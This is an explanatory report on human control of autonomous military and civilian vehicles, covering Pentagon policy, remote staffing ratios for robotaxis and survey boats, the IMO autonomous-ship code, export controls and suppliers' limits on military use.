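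The military case against a stricter rule depends mostly on speed and communications. The Pentagon's guidance on choosing targets, revised in April 2026, warns that the speed of war and enemies' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". An autonomous weapon can also keep working when jamming cuts it off from its operator. A force that waits for human approval could lose to one that doesn't. Trump's memorandum claims that America's competitors already use autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight.

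Supporters of a treaty can reply that speed matters mainly in defence against missiles and drones, which a treaty could treat separately. Sea mines, for example, don't require a response within seconds. A weapon that loses contact could be programmed to attack only targets a person had already approved, or to turn back. Even according to the new targeting guidance, relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas".

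Defenders of the American approach can answer that a crewed ship under missile attack and a drone boat hunting a smuggler need different kinds of supervision, so a single standard would be too strict for one or too loose for the other. A treaty would also be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software update could remove a boat's need for human permission. People also make terrible mistakes, as the title of Ramos's *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026) suggests, though he draws on his service in a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan to argue for human judgment.

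The strongest of these objections is that verification is difficult, but that doesn't justify leaving "appropriate" undefined in a country's own rules. The Pentagon can inspect its own software and time its operators. It could set a separate minimum decision time for each type of weapon, so missile defence and patrol boats wouldn't need the same figure.

Governments discuss the subject in a group of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), the group's first session of the year ended on 6 March with sharp disagreements. Several states wanted binding language requiring "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The group was working on recommendations for a conference of the treaty's members in November 2026. A new protocol takes effect only six months after 20 states accept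 it, so no protocol agreed there could be in force yet.

The United States and some of its rivals have been on the same side in the disagreement over a pre-emptive ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* included the United States, Britain, Israel and Russia in an older list of governments that opposed a ban. The governments on the list didn't all favour the same alternative, and some may have changed their positions since.

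### American policy in late 2026

The revised targeting guidance describes a move from systems in which a person initiates actions (human in the loop) to ones in which AI initiates them and a person monitors (human on the loop). The Pentagon expects to make this change for some decisions, but it hasn't announced that it will stop requiring human judgment.

The Pentagon has also objected to limits set by its suppliers. Early in 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). In his June memorandum, he told agencies to make sure no company could block the use of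 an AI system that American forces depend on.

Some members of Congress want firmer rules. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. The bill would write both the phrase about human judgment and the senior review into law. It would also require ways to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, as well as records of how the weapon selected its targets. The House committee's version gives the Pentagon more freedom, and in the summer it was uncertain whether the final law would include the Senate's rules.

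Stricter rules would also need people to enforce them. The Senate bill relies on the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, but Liang reports that the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that teaches those principles had filled only three of its ten posts. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to show how common these problems are.

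The Pentagon wants autonomous systems to reach its forces faster. In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told reviewers to finish legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Two days later he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for the project, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

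### Why people still control unarmed vehicles

The directive isn't the reason soldiers still drive lead trucks or sailors still watch a boat that tows a sonar, because its first version already exempted unarmed, uncrewed platforms (Department of Defense, 2012). Most of the human work in the documented cases is due to technical problems. The Army's following trucks couldn't judge a route, and the Navy's mine-clearing boat needs people to prepare it and examine its sonar record. Ukraine isn't subject to the directive, yet almost all its supply robots have drivers.

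The Army has wanted driverless convoys for years and still doesn't have them, which suggests that policy isn't the main obstacle to reducing the number of people needed. In October 2026 its acting secretary called for faster fielding of autonomous breaching systems and supply boats by fiscal 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. An order like that can provide money and remove paperwork, but it doesn't solve practical problems such as freeing a robot stuck in a crater.

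Other laws matter more when civilians are nearby. If a navy can't show that its software meets the lookout rule in the collision regulations, it has a legal reason to keep a person watching. That reason is partly technical, since better software would make the rule easier to meet with fewer people.

The legal and technical reasons for requiring an operator's approval are harder to separate for mine-destroying vehicles. Approval helps keep the weapon in the semi-autonomous class, but it also avoids wasting charges. A vehicle that attacked every suspicious object in the main lane at Hormuz would have used nearly 95% of its charges on harmless objects.

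Policy probably has the most influence over armed boats, but even for them the directive allows more autonomy than the Navy has publicly described. The tighter limits may come from the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when a force may fire. Commanders can change those rules much faster than the Pentagon can rewrite a directive.

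## The same technology in civilian and military use

Driverless taxis and trucks do much the same job as an army's supply trucks, though they don't face an enemy. The companies that run them want to pay for as few remote staff as possible, so their staffing shows how few are needed with current technology in good conditions. Driving software, sonar and engineers also move between civilian and military work, which makes it hard to export a survey boat that a navy could not arm.

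### Remote staff for driverless taxis and trucks

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies about the people who assist their vehicles remotely. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in six cities, gave the clearest answer. According to its *Advice not control* (2026), about 70 of these agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent.

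The agents don't supervise particular cars, so this figure isn't a span of control. Waymo's letter to Markey says they only answer requests, although The News International's *Waymo and Tesla cars rely on remote human operators, not just AI* describes them as monitoring the 3,000 vehicles. When a car encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a request, which software passes to a free agent with the right training. The exchange typically lasts seconds, and the agent is then available for another request. Many of the 3,000 cars are parked or charging. Waymo's cars drive over four million miles a week, so at an assumed average speed of 20 mph, about 1,190 would be moving at any moment, or 17 per agent.

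The other companies disclosed less:

| Company | Remote staff on duty | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | About 70 for 3,000 cars | Advise, and in rare cases move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph |
| Tesla | Not disclosed | Advise, change the route, and drive at up to 10 mph as a last resort |
| Aurora (trucks) | Not disclosed | Advise |
| Motional | Not disclosed | Approve the car's plan or suggest another |
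| May Mobility | Not disclosed | Approve the car's plan or suggest another |

All seven companies refused to say how often people help their vehicles, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. But Waymo's other figures put an upper limit on how much help its cars could receive. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and the cars provide over 400,000 rides in that time. Agents working without pause could therefore spend at most about 106 seconds on each ride, on average. That rules out continuous remote driving but leaves time for several short requests per ride.

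Human Progress, a project of the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that Waymo's ratio of 70 agents to 3,000 cars shows the software handles the vast majority of situations by itself, which is a fair conclusion for the cities where Waymo operates. Human Progress also reports that Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles but have since loosened the rule. It was partly meant to protect taxi drivers' jobs, so it doesn't show how many cars one person could handle.

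The number on duty is also much smaller than the number employed. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's remote specialists work 12-hour shifts, alternating between three and four days a week. They average 42 hours a week, so keeping one seat filled day and night takes four people. If each agent worked 40 hours a week, Waymo would need nearly 300 agents to keep 70 on duty around the clock. Waymo writes in its letter that these agents are a relatively small part of the staff who support the fleet, so there are far fewer than 43 cars per employee.

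The need for help seems to be falling. Motional's letter reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of the company's remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by early 2026, after its cars got better at changing lanes to avoid them. These are shares of the total, so they don't show how much the total fell. Philip Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told The News International that people will have a role in the safety of these vehicles for the foreseeable future.

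### Advice to a car that can stop

When an Aurora truck meets an unusual road closure, it sends a specialist a request for advice. The specialist might suggest a way around, but can't steer, brake or accelerate the truck. The truck follows the suggestion only if its sensors show that it can do so safely. If nobody answers, the truck pulls off the road by itself.

A remote driver has to react to every change on the road, so any delay in the link is dangerous. Motional told Markey's office that information takes about 300 milliseconds to travel from the car to the remote centre and 80 milliseconds to travel back. Its staff don't drive the cars, but if they did, a car at 30 mph would travel about five metres during that round trip, and further while the driver reacted. The delay hardly matters to an adviser when the car is stationary. Tesla's remote staff can take direct control only of a stationary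 car, and Tesla says in its letter that they do so only after every other option has failed.

Remote advice can still cause harm. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information. The companies say their cars reject unsafe suggestions, but this car followed one. Although Markey is a critic of the industry, his office is right that the incident weakens this assurance.

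Sharing human agents among thousands of cars works only while the cars need help at different times. Thubron reports in *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team* that during a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, a sudden rise in requests to Waymo's staff overwhelmed the system, and groups of its cars sat motionless at intersections. The length of each request also affects the delay. If 700 cars requested help from 70 agents at once and each request took 30 seconds, the agents would finish in five minutes. At five minutes per request, the last passengers would wait most of an hour.

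An army should expect this kind of surge, because one attack can block several routes, damage several trucks and jam all their radios. A stopped taxi inconveniences its passenger and the drivers behind it, and the company can send someone to fetch it, but a supply truck that stops under fire becomes an easy target and holds up the trucks behind it.

An enemy can also deliberately make vehicles stop. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. A software update might let a truck ignore a cone, but the enemy would then try something else, such as placing a dummy in the road to look like a person. If soldiers program the truck to keep moving, it may run over a real person.

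Waymo's ratio of 43 cars per agent is a poor guide to how many army trucks one soldier could supervise. Waymo can let its cars wait for help because waiting is nearly always safe. To reach the same ratio near the front, an army would need trucks that could decide on their own whether to stop, hide, turn back or drive on.

### Survey vessels and the code for autonomous ships

Some survey companies already run uncrewed boats from land. The Dutch company Fugro, for example, uses onshore centres to control 12-metre boats that carry sonar and a small underwater inspection robot. Survey companies don't appear to have published staffing figures as clear as Waymo's. Their work is also harder to share out among staff as short requests because, as with the Navy's mine-clearing boat, somebody has to check the sonar record as well as watch for other vessels.

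In May 2026 the IMO, the United Nations shipping agency, adopted a safety code for autonomous ships. *IMO Adopts First-Ever Global Rules for Autonomous Ships* (Schuler, 2026) describes it as the first international framework for such vessels. The code took effect on 1 July but is voluntary. The IMO expects to adopt a binding version by July 2030 that would take effect in 2032 (*New international framework will regulate ships*, IMO, 2026).

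IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) contains the full text. Several of its provisions affect how many ships one person could supervise:

- **A human master.** Every ship should have a human master who is responsible for it and can intervene, whether or not that person is aboard.
- **Readiness to take over.** Remote operators should always be able to take over from the software, and should have ample time and enough information to understand the situation first.
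- **Staffing for each ship.** A control centre that runs several ships needs a separate document for each, setting out the minimum crew. It also needs an overall plan for keeping watch, approved by every government that issued one of those documents.
- **Approval for a second ship.** If a centre has approval to control one ship and adds another, the government may have to review the assumptions behind its approval.
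- **Fallback states.** A ship that leaves the conditions it was designed for should enter a safe state that its designers chose and tested in advance. Riskier ships may need more than one such state available at any time.

The fourth provision differs sharply from the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The directive does not clearly require a new review when a navy raises the number of armed boats per operator.

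The second and fifth provisions depend on each other when one person supervises several vessels. Suppose an operator supervises four survey boats. Once every 20 hours of normal running, each boat has a problem that its software can't solve, and the operator needs 30 minutes to deal with it. If the problems are independent, two or more boats will need the operator at the same time for about two and a half hours in a 30-day month. During those hours, at least one boat has to stay safe without help. That is easy if it can hold its position in open water, but much harder if a current is carrying it towards rocks or an oil platform. A government could reasonably approve four boats per operator in open water and one near such hazards.

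The code leaves out many of the vessels discussed here. It covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). Gross tonnage measures a ship's internal volume, and a 12-metre survey boat is far below the limit. IMO does invite governments to apply the code to smaller vessels as far as practicable. The code also excludes warships, naval auxiliaries and other government ships on non-commercial service. The same boat could therefore come under different rules depending on whether a survey company or a navy owned it.

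Kei (2026) writes in *MASS Momentum* that the shipping industry's interest has shifted from ships with no human involvement towards ships that people supervise or support remotely. Kei is a vice president at ABS, an organisation that certifies ships, so he sees many of the designs that companies want approved.

### From desert races to taxis, and from highways to the Army

American robotaxis grew partly out of military efforts to develop driverless vehicles. In 2000 Congress set a goal of making a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles uncrewed by 2015. To attract new ideas, DARPA organised a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert in 2004. No vehicle got farther than eight miles. A year later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and a team from Stanford University won. Google hired that team's leader, Sebastian Thrun, to start the project that became Waymo.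 Chris Urmson, who helped lead the winning team in DARPA's 2007 city race, later ran Google's project and then co-founded Aurora.

Civilian companies got robotaxis onto city streets, while the armed forces fell far short of their own goal. The companies could choose cities with good weather, map every street beforehand and keep their cars away from places the software couldn't handle, but an army has less freedom to choose its roads.

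Civilian software then began moving back into military use. In 2022 the Defense Innovation Unit and the Army gave Kodiak, a driverless-trucking company, a contract worth about $50 million to adapt its highway software for reconnaissance vehicles. The Army later took the same approach when it decided to buy commercial kits for its convoy trucks. Parts such as computers, cameras and electronic brakes transfer easily. Software trained to follow painted lanes needs much more work before it can assess a muddy track, and a remote assistance centre that relies on vehicles being able to stop safely may need a complete redesign.

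A company can also work on military and civilian vehicles at the same time. Robotic Research, which made the kits for the Army's first convoy trucks, joined a project to automate full-size electric buses in Connecticut. Pulling a bus up close to a platform requires many of the same abilities as keeping a truck close to the lead vehicle's path.

The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in Massachusetts developed the REMUS underwater vehicle with money from the Navy. In 2003 the Navy used small REMUS vehicles to search for mines with sonar at the Iraqi port of Umm Qasr. In 2011 a search team used a larger model for the same kind of sonar search and found the wreck of an Air France airliner almost four kilometres down in the Atlantic.

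Humanitarian demining has also contributed to military work and gained from it. The Croatian company DOK-ING built remote-controlled machines to clear mines left from the war of the 1990s. The US Army bought one of its models, which beats the ground with a rotating flail, for its engineers. In the other direction, the Army developed a handheld detector that combines a metal detector with ground-penetrating radar, and the HALO Trust, a demining charity, has used it in Cambodia. The radar helps deminers tell mines from nails, so they avoid digging up thousands of harmless objects.

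Demining with these machines still requires people. After a flail has gone over a field, deminers or dogs usually check the ground again, because farmers and children will walk on it. As with sonar at sea, a faster first pass can just move the backlog to the people who do the checking.

### When a supply or survey vehicle carries a weapon

A vehicle that can carry a load along a route can usually do so whatever the load is. Of the three loops of vehicle control, steering and navigation can keep nearly the same software when the owner changes the third, the mission. Many designers encourage this by giving a vehicle a flat deck, a standard power supply and a data connection, which let a customer replace a stretcher with a radio, a camera or a weapon.

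Some of Ukraine's ground robots carry guns, mines or explosive charges instead of supplies. THeMIS, a tracked robot from the Estonian company Milrem, has versions for carrying cargo, casualties or weapons. In October 2025 Oshkosh, which makes the U.S. Army's convoy trucks, displayed a truck designed to drive itself while carrying a launcher for four Tomahawk cruise missiles.

The clearest example at sea is the Surveyor, a 20-metre uncrewed vessel that the American company Saildrone designed to map the deep ocean. In October 2025, Saildrone and the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin announced plans to fit it with a missile launcher. A survey vessel suits this role because it can already stay at sea for long periods, communicate by satellite and carry heavy equipment.

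Armed groups can make simpler conversions. Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons, found that the Houthis in Yemen had turned patrol boats that the United Arab Emirates had given to Yemen's coast guard into remote-controlled boats packed with explosives. A crude weapon like this is much easier to build than a dependable survey vessel because a boat on a one-way attack doesn't have to be reliable for months, avoid every collision or return for maintenance.

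Adding a launcher is difficult even when the armed and unarmed versions of a vehicle share a chassis. The armed version needs a stable mount, a way to find and identify targets, secure communications and controls that prevent accidental firing. In the United States, it also becomes subject to the Pentagon's rules on human judgment and legal review. The unarmed version's safety record is of limited use in assessing the armed one, since years of mapping the seabed provide no evidence that the software can tell a warship from a ferry.

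Converting some vehicles to carry weapons can also endanger those that remain unarmed. If an enemy knows that some supply trucks carry missiles, it has more reason to attack every truck that looks similar. In 2022, Iranian forces seized several unarmed Saildrones that the US Navy was operating in the Middle East, then returned them. A company using similar craft to map the seabed for a wind farm would face a greater risk if any craft of that shape might be carrying missiles.

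### What export controls cover

Export controls require a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Most Western countries base their lists on the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 countries. One of its lists covers weapons and the other covers dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The second list treats similar kinds of autonomy very differently:

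| Item | What the lists generally control | What they generally leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Drone aircraft | Those that can fly out of the operator's sight for an hour or more, and some that fly for 30 minutes in strong gusts | Most small hobby drones |
| Underwater vehicles | Those that can decide their own course without help from a person at the time | Simple inspection robots on a cable |
| Uncrewed boats and trucks | Those designed or modified for military use | Ordinary civilian ones, even if they steer themselves |
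| Thermal cameras | Many of the more capable ones | Many that take nine or fewer pictures a second, and some built into passenger cars |
| Software | Programs specially designed for controlled equipment | Programs that anyone can freely obtain |

An underwater survey vehicle can therefore need a licence because it navigates by itself, while a self-steering boat that tows a similar sonar may need one only if the sonar or another component is on the list. This is partly because governments have worried about submarines for decades, whereas driverless trucks and boats became practical much more recently.

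Lists like these work best for finished products and rare components. A conversion kit for a truck may consist of cameras, a computer and electric motors, all on general sale, so no single item needs a licence. Software is even harder to control, because a licence requirement can't make a program secret again once it is public. ArduPilot, a free autopilot program that hobbyists helped create, can steer aircraft, boats and ground vehicles, and Ukraine used it in the drones that attacked Russian bomber bases in June 2025.

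Governments try to fill these gaps with catch-all rules. Under European Union law, an exporter may need a licence even for an unlisted product if it knows, or a government has told it, that the product is for military use in a country under an arms embargo. The United States applies a similar rule to certain exports to countries including China and Russia. These rules depend on somebody knowing the true buyer, but a dealer in a third country can order ten survey boats for a harbour authority and resell three of them.

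International export control lists are slow to change because all members, including Russia, have to agree. China isn't a member and has its own controls, including limits since 2023 on exports of some drones and parts. If member countries restrict a common component, buyers may still be able to get it from China, and vice versa.

Stricter controls would hinder civilian users. Suppose a demining charity can work for 26 weeks a year before the rains. If a machine stands idle for six weeks while a part from abroad is licensed, it loses 23% of its season. A large arms company has staff who handle licences, but a charity or small survey firm may not. A survey company might also need new permission each time it moves a boat to another country.

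Export controls can hurt a country's own manufacturers, as happened with American satellites. In 1999 the United States began treating commercial satellites as weapons for export purposes, after concerns that American companies had helped China improve its rockets. American manufacturers then lost market share, and foreign competitors advertised satellites free of American parts. The government relaxed the rules in 2014. Other market changes also hurt American companies, so the controls can't explain the whole decline, but they clearly gave customers a reason to buy elsewhere.

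This experience supports narrow controls. Requiring a licence for every camera or free autopilot program would burden thousands of harmless users and hardly slow a determined army. Controls are more likely to work on equipment that civilians rarely need, such as weapon mounts, software that selects targets and radios that resist heavy jamming. Even some of this equipment has civilian uses, since a survey boat near a war zone may need a radio that resists jamming.

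### Companies that accept, limit or refuse military work

Kodiak and Saildrone have taken on military customers while keeping their civilian ones. The strongest argument for doing so is that driverless convoys keep soldiers away from roadside bombs. If an engineer refuses to work on an army truck, a soldier may still have to drive it. However, a supplier can't be sure that the truck will carry only food and fuel.

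Other companies accept some military work and refuse the rest. In 2014 Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian manufacturer, promised not to build weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement, but said it would continue to supply armed forces with robots for jobs such as logistics and reconnaissance. In 2022 Boston Dynamics, Clearpath and four other companies pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others do so. They said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence. ArduPilot's developers have a code of conduct against knowingly helping people turn the program into a weapon, though the licence lets anyone use it.

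Employees sometimes push a company to limit its military work more than its managers had planned. In 2018 thousands of Google workers protested a Pentagon project that used the company's software to analyse drone video. Google did not renew the contract, and the Pentagon continued the project with other suppliers. Refusing such work may satisfy an engineer's conscience and delay a project, but it rarely stops the project when competitors can do the same work.

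A company can enforce limits on a service more easily than on a machine it has sold. In 2023 SpaceX said it had acted to limit Ukraine's use of its Starlink satellite service for controlling attack drones. It could do this because every terminal depends on the company's network. A manufacturer that has sold a robot can refuse to repair it or update its software, but it can't stop the owner from mounting a gun on it.

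That power worries armies because a force that relies on a supplier for satellite links, software updates or remote assistance could lose the use of its vehicles in the middle of a war because of a decision by the supplier's board. To prevent this, President Trump ordered in June 2026 that no company should be able to block an AI system American forces depend on. Such a requirement would also take away companies' most practical way to enforce their own limits, so they would have to decide before the sale whether to supply an army at all.
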